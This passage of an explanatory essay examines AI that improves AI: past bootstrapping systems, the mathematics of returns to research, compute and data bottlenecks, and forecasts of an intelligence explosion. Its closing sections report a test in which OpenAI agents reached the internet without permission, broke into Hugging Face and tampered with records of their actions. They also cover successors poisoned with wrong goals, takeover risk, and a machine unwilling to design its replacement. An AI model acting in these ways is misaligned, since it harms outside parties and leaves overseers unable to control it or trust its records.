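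METR is fairly independent. According to AP, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It has also criticised Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* faulted the company's February 2026 risk report for relying on staff surveys and for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. METR also read public and private versions of an August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

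An outside check would first need scores for models that a company has not released. METR's analysis includes three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that without them, a reader could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anyone who relies on released models learns about an acceleration months late.

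The checkers would also need to know how much computing went into training and experiments, since a company that doubles both its computing and its use of agents can't tell from the results alone which of them helped. To check the automation index, people outside Anthropic could rate a random sample of the same work and see whether their ratings match Claude's. To measure the effect on individual researchers, a company could give its teams the newest model at different times, in random order, and compare what they achieve. This would slow the company somewhat, but it would replace the polls with an experiment.

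*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would be harder to inflate with unimportant tasks. One is the capital share of spending on AI R&D, roughly the part that pays for computers instead of people. An auditor could calculate this share from a company's accounts, and it should rise if AI systems are replacing researchers. A rise would not be conclusive, because the share also goes up when a company buys more computers for larger training runs. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up safety research as much as everything else. On this question, Anthropic has reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing the company used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the part used by AI-driven research.

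Anthropic says it will publish its measurements regularly. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. McCandlish promised that the company would publish a separate report on the speed of its progress within weeks of METR's report.

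## Why the returns come late

A bootstrap can take a long time to produce results even if the method is sound. Automating a task takes work before it saves any, the tasks left to people limit the speed of the whole project, and improvements usually get harder to find. These mechanisms might explain why CAIA and Cyc were still far from their goals after thirty years. But a method that will never succeed also produces poor early results, so anyone who attributes poor results to a delay needs a way to distinguish a slow method from a failing one.

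### The six cases side by side

The table takes one example from each case.

| System | Seed | What it could change | What stayed fixed | How changes were judged | Time until useful results | Where progress stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIA | Handwritten engine and rules | Its methods and its own C code | Pitrat's role in choosing what to change | Pitrat ran it and looked at the results | Unclear; about 15% of modules self-programmed after some 30 years | Interpreting its results |
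| Eurisko | Handwritten heuristics and concepts | Heuristics and nearly all its code | A small protected part of the code | Scores, simulations and Lenat's own reading | 5 years (1976–1981) | Few valuable new heuristics |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) | Coding agent using a language model | Its own Python code | The language model, benchmark and search rules | Benchmark scores | 2 weeks | Unknown; runs ended after 80 iterations |
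| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models and a working program | The parts a user marks | The goal and the evaluator | Automatic scores | Already in use when announced | Problems without a score; only 1% off Gemini's training time |
| The AI Scientist | Existing language models | Research questions, experiments and papers | The language models | AI and human reviewers | About 1 year, for a workshop paper | Telling good papers from bad |
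| Anthropic's own research | Claude models | Code, experiments and later models | People's control of the main goals | Benchmarks, automated checks and people | Under 2 years from Claude Code to a measured speed-up | No clear stall, but human review is a bottleneck |

The times are not directly comparable because the DGM's two weeks exclude the years a company spent developing the language model it started from, whereas Pitrat and Lenat had to write their systems' starting knowledge themselves.

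Progress often stalled at something the system could not change. CAIA produced more suggestions than Pitrat could use, and the DGM's developers expected its fixed language model to limit it. Eurisko was an exception. It could change almost all of its code but still found few good heuristics, because being able to change everything helps little when a system rarely knows which changes are worth trying.

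### Costs come before savings

Suppose each version of an AI system takes 100 person-years to build, and a team automates 15% of the work. That saves 15 person-years per version. If the automation itself took 30 person-years to build, the team is still 15 behind at the end of the first version. It breaks even on the second and comes out ahead on the third, which ends fifteen years after the start if each version takes five years.

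A bootstrapping team doesn't stop after automating one part. Suppose it spends another 30 person-years on every version, and each time automates another 15% of the original work. The table compares its total savings with those of a team that automates once:

| Versions built | Automates once | Automates more each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | −15 |
| 2 | 0 | −15 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 |
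| 5 | 45 | 75 |
| 6 | 60 | 135 |

The bootstrapping team breaks even one version later but has saved more than twice as much after six versions. After only two, the team that stopped would look like the better choice. These figures are invented and are based on the assumption that every part takes the same effort to automate. If the later parts are much harder, the bootstrapping team may never catch up.

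Some of the early cost also goes into things the team will throw away, such as Porcheron's starter language.

AlphaEvolve largely avoided this problem. Google had already developed Gemini for other purposes, so AlphaEvolve's savings didn't have to cover the cost of developing it. The better scheduling rule also saved computing power from the day Google installed it.

### The part left to people

Let p be the share of a project's working time that AI takes over. Even if AI does that part instantly, people still have to do the rest, so the project can speed up by a factor of at most

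1 / (1 − p).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.18 |
| 26% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Three of these percentages appear in the cases: CAIA programmed about 15% of its modules, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code. None of them measures a share of working time. If researchers spend 40% of their time on code and AI does over 80% of that, it does over 32% of their work. The limit on the speedup is then about 1.5 times, rather than the 5 times it would be if AI did 80% of all their work.

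The formula gives a slow start followed by acceleration, even if nobody gets better at automating. Suppose a team automates one percentage point of the original work every year, and AI does the automated work instantly. The team needs 50 years to double its speed, 25 more to double it again, and 12.5 for the next doubling. Automating the last few tasks therefore increases speed far more than automating the first few. In practice people tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so the team would probably automate less of the work each year as it approached those last tasks.

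Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI makes experiments very cheap, researchers might run many more of them and spend less time choosing each one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a number σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With unlimited computing for the automated tasks, the greatest possible speed-up is

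(1 − p)<sup>−1/(1 − σ)</sup>,

where p is now the share of research tasks that AI can do. If σ is 0, this is the same as Amdahl's law. At the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the limit at 26% rises from 1.35 to about 2.2, and the limit at 80% rises from 5 to about 62. Small differences in how flexibly researchers can work therefore make an enormous difference late in a bootstrap and a modest one early on.

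### Returns to research

Pitrat's acceleration also depends on whether better systems speed up research more than the difficulty of the remaining improvements slows it down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers that write papers.

At first there is one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

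The returns to research, r, express this as a single number. Let A be the quality of the software and R the total research effort so far, in suitable units. Then

A = R<sup>r</sup>.

To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2<sup>1/r</sup>. If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast, so R grows at rate A. Each doubling of A therefore takes

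2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>(1−r)/r</sup>

times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, if the first takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10, 20, 40 and 80 years |
| 1 | The same | 10, 10, 10 and 10 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 10, 7.1, 5 and 3.5 years |

At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 34 years, though real progress would hit some physical limit first. The first two doublings take 17 of those years, so half the time goes into making the software only four times as good.

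The early years look even worse when people do nearly all the research. If their effort stays constant, R grows by the same amount each year, and each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as long as the last, or 1.41 times as long at r = 2. The same project would therefore slow down while people did the work and speed up once AI did it, even with r unchanged, so a slowdown in CAIA's early progress would not have proved Pitrat wrong.

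### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought collects these central estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
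| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

These figures are rough. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The figure for algorithms in general comes from comparing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency with 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates, and the number of graduates is a poor measure of how much work went into better algorithms.

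Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software today. They raised their estimate to allow for new abilities and for separate improvements that multiply each other's effects, each of which might double r. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a period in which computing power stops growing. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range allows for progress to either speed up or slow down.

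Whatever r is now, it can't stay above 1 forever. On fixed hardware there must be some best possible software, and r falls to zero as researchers approach it. Forethought sees no reason why this limit should lie just above human ability.

Tadepalli argues that a single number for returns combines two different kinds of improvement. AI can become more efficient, so that the same computers do more of the work it can already do, or more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks. Improving only efficiency adds automated researchers but leaves progress limited by the tasks people still have to do, while improving only capability spreads the same automated workforce over more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

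His estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that account for uncertainty in all the inputs, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. That share rises from zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that progress. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for training and experiments.

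### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think that, at present, AI progress would probably not keep accelerating without more people or computers, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that returns to research are about 1, because estimates suggest that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. Research effort must then double for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. Since each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, each point must raise research effort by about 15% to keep up that pace.

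Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If all the gain came from these 16 points, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the real feedback may be even weaker.

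Their conclusion is sensitive to r, however. They cite one estimate that AI software becomes ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the staff's estimate would imply a self-sustaining acceleration. If Claude had only doubled productivity, each point would have added about 4%, which is below either threshold. Measuring r and the effect on researchers therefore matters more than refining the model.

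A feedback loop can be strong without sustaining itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor. A neutron can split a uranium atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to. Each time the physicist Enrico Fermi pulled a control rod out another step, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. After the last step k was 1.0006, and the number doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down.

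The figures from Cunningham and colleagues correspond to a k of about 0.56. A 1% improvement in software from an outside source would lead to another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI could therefore roughly double the pace of progress, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, while progress still depended on adding staff and computing power. The two findings are compatible but too uncertain to confirm each other.

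The feedback could also weaken as agents use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human labour cost about $2,500 per 1% gain. The agents found gains cheaply at first but almost none after spending a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, and newer agents may get further. But some improvements have a fixed limit for any agent. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

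### Computing as a limit

Automated AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If their number grew while total computing power stayed fixed, each could run fewer experiments. Progress would then reach a limit unless careful thought can replace experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether computing and researchers' labour can substitute for each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so if computing and labour are good substitutes, companies should have used much more computing per researcher. The measure is again σ, this time between computing and researchers' labour, and labour can make up for scarce computing only if σ is above 1.

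They counted computing in two ways and got opposite answers. Using the raw amount of computing, they estimated σ at 2.58. But an experiment on a state-of-the-art model needs more computing as models grow, so they also counted how many such experiments each company could afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

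The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training did.

Forethought gives several reasons why fixed computing might not stop progress:

- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same computers can run more of them.
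- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.
- A large supply of AI researchers could design experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop the uninformative ones early.
- Some improvements, such as better instructions or tools for an existing model, need little computing.

This reply has a weakness, which is that past progress happened while computing power was growing. Researchers may have found so many improvements because each larger generation of models made new, easy ones possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. But they also suggest this could be because researchers expected to have more computing power and so looked for methods suited to large models. With fixed computing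 power, researchers might have looked for other methods and found them.

Training a large model may also take months, and each step of a bootstrap that retrains its model takes at least that long. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still give the model the equivalent of ten times as much computing. This would help only while such gains kept coming, so long training runs might delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

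Computing is still growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. The bottleneck for CAIA was Pitrat's own time, not computing.

### Data as a limit

An AI system can learn to write correct code from examples that a computer generates and checks, but it may not be able to learn other parts of research this way. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that much of the knowledge needed for tasks such as running a huge computing cluster or choosing promising research directions exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done.

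Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks AI developers would need months of these recordings to start, would fail on their first attempt, and would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI models, says experts are already the bottleneck because few people know enough to create good tasks in subjects such as computer security.

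Davidson replies that AI systems may learn to need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, which shows that this is possible. An AI system that learned as efficiently could acquire most skills from generated examples and use a small amount of real data to check itself. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data they lack, since they already spend billions a year on data.

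The teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers can discover how to do it within months. Reed expects them to be particularly poor at inventing new approaches like this. Both sides expect the obstacle to be overcome eventually, so they mostly disagree about how long the slow phase will last.

### Slow or mistaken

All these mechanisms make early failure easy to excuse. Neural networks disappointed people for decades before larger datasets and faster processors made them useful, so poor early results do not show that an approach is wrong. But people choose examples like this in hindsight, and they have forgotten many other approaches that failed for decades and kept failing.

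Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate about intelligence explosions should say which observations would prove it wrong. Pitrat's prediction was weak by this standard. He gave no date by which progress should speed up, and he expected his hopes to take about a century to come true, so nothing that happened to CAIA in his lifetime could have refuted him.

Lenat made a better prediction, because he estimated how much work Cyc would need before it could teach itself. His team did about that much work, and the prediction failed. The prediction becomes untestable if its defenders can always explain a failure by saying that the estimate was too low.

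Pitrat could have tested his idea without waiting for CAIA to succeed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) suggests measuring whether each new version, built with the last one's help, needs less effort for a similar gain or achieves a bigger gain with the same resources. A bootstrap can pass this test while it is still slow and unimpressive. Similarly, Fermi didn't have to wait for his reactor to run away, because he had calculated in advance which layer of uranium would bring k to 1.

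The amount of work per improvement doesn't by itself show whether bootstrapping is working. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that improvements can take more and more work while progress still accelerates, if enough additional work is done in parallel. A test therefore has to compare an old version of the system with a new one on similar tasks with equal resources. Pitrat could have kept a copy of CAIA from 1990 and automated some modules with its help and others with the latest version, choosing at random which version to use for each. If the newer version had saved him no more time than the old one after ten years, the problem would probably have been the method rather than its slow start. Lenat could have compared how many good heuristics Eurisko found in a new field with and without the ones it had already discovered.

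The DGM experiments included a comparison of this kind, with a version in which the original agent made every change. The full system did better, which is evidence that the improved agents helped. But their help could still have shrunk with each generation, so evidence of acceleration would require repeating the comparison over several generations and finding that the advantage grew.

Without such tests, we can't yet judge CAIA. The evidence against Cyc's original plan is stronger. Eurisko produced few new heuristics, which suggests that it needed more than extra time.

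### Whether human text was the missing seed

Pitrat thought that finding the smallest sufficient seed would be extremely hard, and Lenat concluded that a program would need millions of facts before it could learn by reading. Language models may avoid both problems. They learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, so nobody has to decide which facts or rules to include.

The text contains much of what Pitrat and Lenat tried to write down. It includes everyday knowledge, programs, corrections of faulty programs, proofs and discussions of why an experiment failed. Much of this is metaknowledge in Pitrat's sense, though a language model stores it as adjustable numbers instead of rules that it can inspect. The DGM's first agent could therefore edit its own code before it had improved itself, while Porcheron had to write his compiler's meta-rules one by one.

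AlphaEvolve provides some evidence that the seed matters. It gets better results with better language models, so part of its success comes from what the models have learned, not just from the search around them.

Besides text, rule-based researchers lacked today's computing power and training methods. Computing became vastly cheaper between Eurisko and AlphaEvolve, and companies now also train language models by rewarding them for solving problems that a program can check. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, so human examples aren't always necessary, at least where the rules are simple and the result is clear. Lenat might have done much better with a modern computer, although more speed would not have solved the problem of choosing which heuristics to try.

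Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running the same self-improvement loop with language models trained on different amounts of text, while keeping the computing equal. If the loop stopped working below some amount of text, that would support the idea of a minimum seed. They could also use a language model to propose heuristics for Eurisko, which runs again on modern computers. If Eurisko then found good heuristics at a steady rate, its original design was probably sound and lacked only starting knowledge.

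## What is expected to follow when AI builds better AI

The best-known prediction about AI that builds better AI is the intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Sceptics expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, so that progress speeds up only a little or not at all. The predicted consequences range from the elimination of disease to human extinction, and they depend on how fast the systems improve and who controls them.

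### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, made the classic argument in 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then goes like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
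3. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good never stated step 3, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes as implicit. It is also the weakest step, because a better designer may face a harder design problem. Good's conclusion follows only if designers improve faster than the problem gets harder, that is, if the returns to research, r, are above 1.

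Good (1962) came closest to defending this step in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This suggests that a better mind needs little extra hardware, but its design could still be very hard to find. In a note printed with the essay, the editor warned that some scientific problems might be so difficult that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a long time. There will be no explosion if AI design is one of these problems.

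As Gizmodo points out, people who quote Good's argument usually leave out the condition about docility, but Good had been thinking about it for years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. In 1962 he noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That would keep the explosion going, but people would still have a selfish machine. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

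Pitrat expected the feedback to begin much earlier, with weak systems, and to build up so slowly that AI would do most of the work of building itself only in the very long term. If people hand over one job at a time for a century, they have decades to notice a problem. In Good's version they get little warning, because the feedback starts only once a machine has surpassed everyone. The AI companies' experience resembles Pitrat's version in one respect, since models that still choose projects badly already speed up research. But METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic doubled within about a year, much faster than Pitrat expected.

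### One project or many firms

I. J. Good thought there should eventually be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about whether one machine or project would get far ahead of all the others. They debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and in person in 2011, and their exchange was published as a book in 2013.

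Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump within a single project, over weeks or hours instead of years. The jump could come from one program or a well-coordinated group of agents. His best evidence was human evolution. Our brains are only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same parts, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. A few modest improvements to the design of a mind may therefore have enormous effects. Evolution couldn't use the intelligence it produced to speed itself up, but an AI system could apply each gain to its own design at once, before anyone outside the project had time to copy it.

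Hanson accepted that machines could make the world economy grow far faster, perhaps doubling every month or so instead of every fifteen years. But he expected the gains to be widely shared. In his view, ability comes mostly from a huge number of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which different people discover. No project can produce as many of these as the rest of the world, so even the leader does better by trading with others than by working alone. He doubted that his imaginary company UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, could outgrow everyone else.

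AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Language models learned from text that millions of people wrote, several companies build leading models, and programmers wrote free versions of AlphaEvolve within months of its announcement. But Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen once AI did most of the research, and no company has reached that point. A few months' lead may also be worth much more when progress is faster.

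### Surroundings, diminishing returns and compilers

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A person's abilities come from a body, an upbringing, books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would soon be limited by the rest. He added that no person has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves, and that doing so takes a civilisation. Science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments, but he thought it advanced at a roughly steady rate even as far more people worked in it.

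Yudkowsky replied that human brains evolved for life on the savannah but are good at many things our ancestors never did, so intelligence can't be as tied to its surroundings as Chollet suggests. A second reply, less obvious in 2017, is that AI companies run many agents together, and the thousands at work inside Anthropic are closer to Chollet's civilisation than to a single brain. Chollet's objection remains strong for fields such as medicine, where knowledge has to come from slow physical experiments.

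The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh made a more mathematical objection that year in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Even if an AI system can improve itself forever, the total improvement may be limited. Suppose it starts with an ability of 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. It keeps improving but never reaches 200. This shows that endless self-improvement doesn't have to lead to an explosion, but not that gains will shrink this quickly or that the limit is close to human ability.

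The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers as his example in a 2021 essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. A compiler that compiles itself gets faster only once, as Porcheron's self-compiling rules should have, and a person has to make any further improvements.

CSET reports that some observers see today's AI tools in much the same way, as a convenience like using a modern programming language instead of machine code. The comparison fits AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, which made Gemini's training a little cheaper without making Gemini any better at finding kernels. It fits the Darwin Gödel Machine less well, because its improved agents wrote changes that the original agent would not have written, and those changes raised scores further. Chiang is right that a system can improve itself once and then stop, but researchers can test whether a particular system has stopped.

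### The September 2026 paper

In September 2026, 22 researchers called on governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is a coherent way for an explosion to happen that fits the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. They do not claim that one will happen. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, which draws on their work on returns to research, so it is not an independent check of that work.

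Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They base this on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon used to double every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If AI could do one-day tasks in September 2026, doubling every three months would bring it to tasks of 128 working days, or about half a year, by June 2028, while doubling every seven months would bring it to only eight days. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the recent trend continuing. Because the time horizon assumes success only about half the time, people would also still need to check which projects the AI had completed.

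If AI could do all the research, a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Their estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million and assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. It doesn't account for the automated researchers having to share the same computers for their experiments.

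To estimate how fast progress would then accelerate, Chan and colleagues use the equation

growth rate of A = c × A<sup>λ − β</sup>,

where A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when there are more researchers, β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves, and r is λ / β. Averaging estimates for three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months. At that speed, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

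The value of λ looks too high. It implies that twice as many researchers would work 2.6 times as fast in total, although Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. Ord, who uses the same kind of equation, says that λ is at most 1. Lowering λ while keeping r the same changes the result as follows:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
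|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.76 times | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.82 times | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.91 times | 44 months |

All three are fast, so correcting λ alone doesn't remove the acceleration. The value of r matters more, but it is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, where progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues accept that the estimates may be too high because they come from a period when computing was growing quickly. The 17 months start when AI does all the research, not in September 2026.

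### How short a generation can get

Ord focuses on the generation time, which is how long a system takes to produce its successor and put it to work. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into a year, and ability rises without limit even if each one adds only the same fixed amount. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and progress in that year stays finite however large each improvement is.

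Economists' models of AI progress often predict that ability becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally, and treats the date as a sign that the model must fail before then. He also shows that ability, A, can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite, for example at the rate A × log A. Starting from 2, and in suitable units of time, A would be about 6.6 after one unit, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. So showing that AI's ability can't become infinite in a finite time doesn't rule out an explosion.

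Training time is a problem for the 17-month estimate, because its ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress developers could make by shortening training or by improving finished models without retraining them.

### Forecasts of slower progress

Chan and colleagues think AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.8 times on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues. The two calculations may not measure exactly the same thing, but the large gap shows how uncertain the strength of the feedback is.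 Naam expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, improvements bring diminishing returns, further progress needs exponentially more computing and money, and there was no sign of acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic weakened the last reason two months later. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support the others. They accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Progress could still accelerate despite rising costs as long as companies kept spending more. Rising costs matter more for an explosion driven by software alone,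 which would have to happen with roughly the computers that already exist.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He thinks both fields contain many discoveries that would be easy for a persistent enough system. But a mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and agents have done much worse on research questions that lack a clear score.

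The economist Noah Smith, who introduced Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion. He may be right about 2040, but the speed of progress still determines whether people have two years or fourteen years to prepare.

### What people could gain

Good expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" and thought human scientists might have to take a secondary role. He also foresaw overpopulation as diseases disappeared and unemployment as robots took over ordinary work, and hoped the machines would suggest solutions. People now expect similar benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, mentions much longer healthy lives, enough material wealth for everyone to live like today's billionaires, and better tools for cooperation and government. Chan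 and colleagues add atom-by-atom manufacturing.

Chan and colleagues expect AI to deliver many of these benefits eventually even at its current pace, so an explosion would mainly bring them forward by years or decades. That could save the life of someone with a fatal disease. But new drugs need trials and new materials need factories, and they accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much if experiments, supply chains and regulation remain slow.

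The same delays could make an explosion more dangerous. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but this would help attackers more than defenders, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace with attack in computer security, where both sides can work at the speed of software.

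### Losing control

If AI systems do most of the research, people may lose the opportunity and the skill to notice mistakes. Chan and colleagues worry that a system with the wrong goals could then "poison" its successors by passing those goals on. Ord makes the same point and adds that large jumps in ability between successive models would keep society from learning from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

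In a test, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents computer-security tasks to do in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. The incident shows that a leading company could fail to contain its own agents, which it would have to do during an intelligence explosion. It doesn't show that AI will corrupt later models, because these agents weren't building a successor.

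Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is one expert's judgement, and he hopes people will be more careful than that. He thinks developers should probably slow down now.

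### Concentrating power

An explosion could also give too much power to the people who control the AI. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack first. AI could also replace the officials whose cooperation a government now needs, which would make it easier to seize or keep power.

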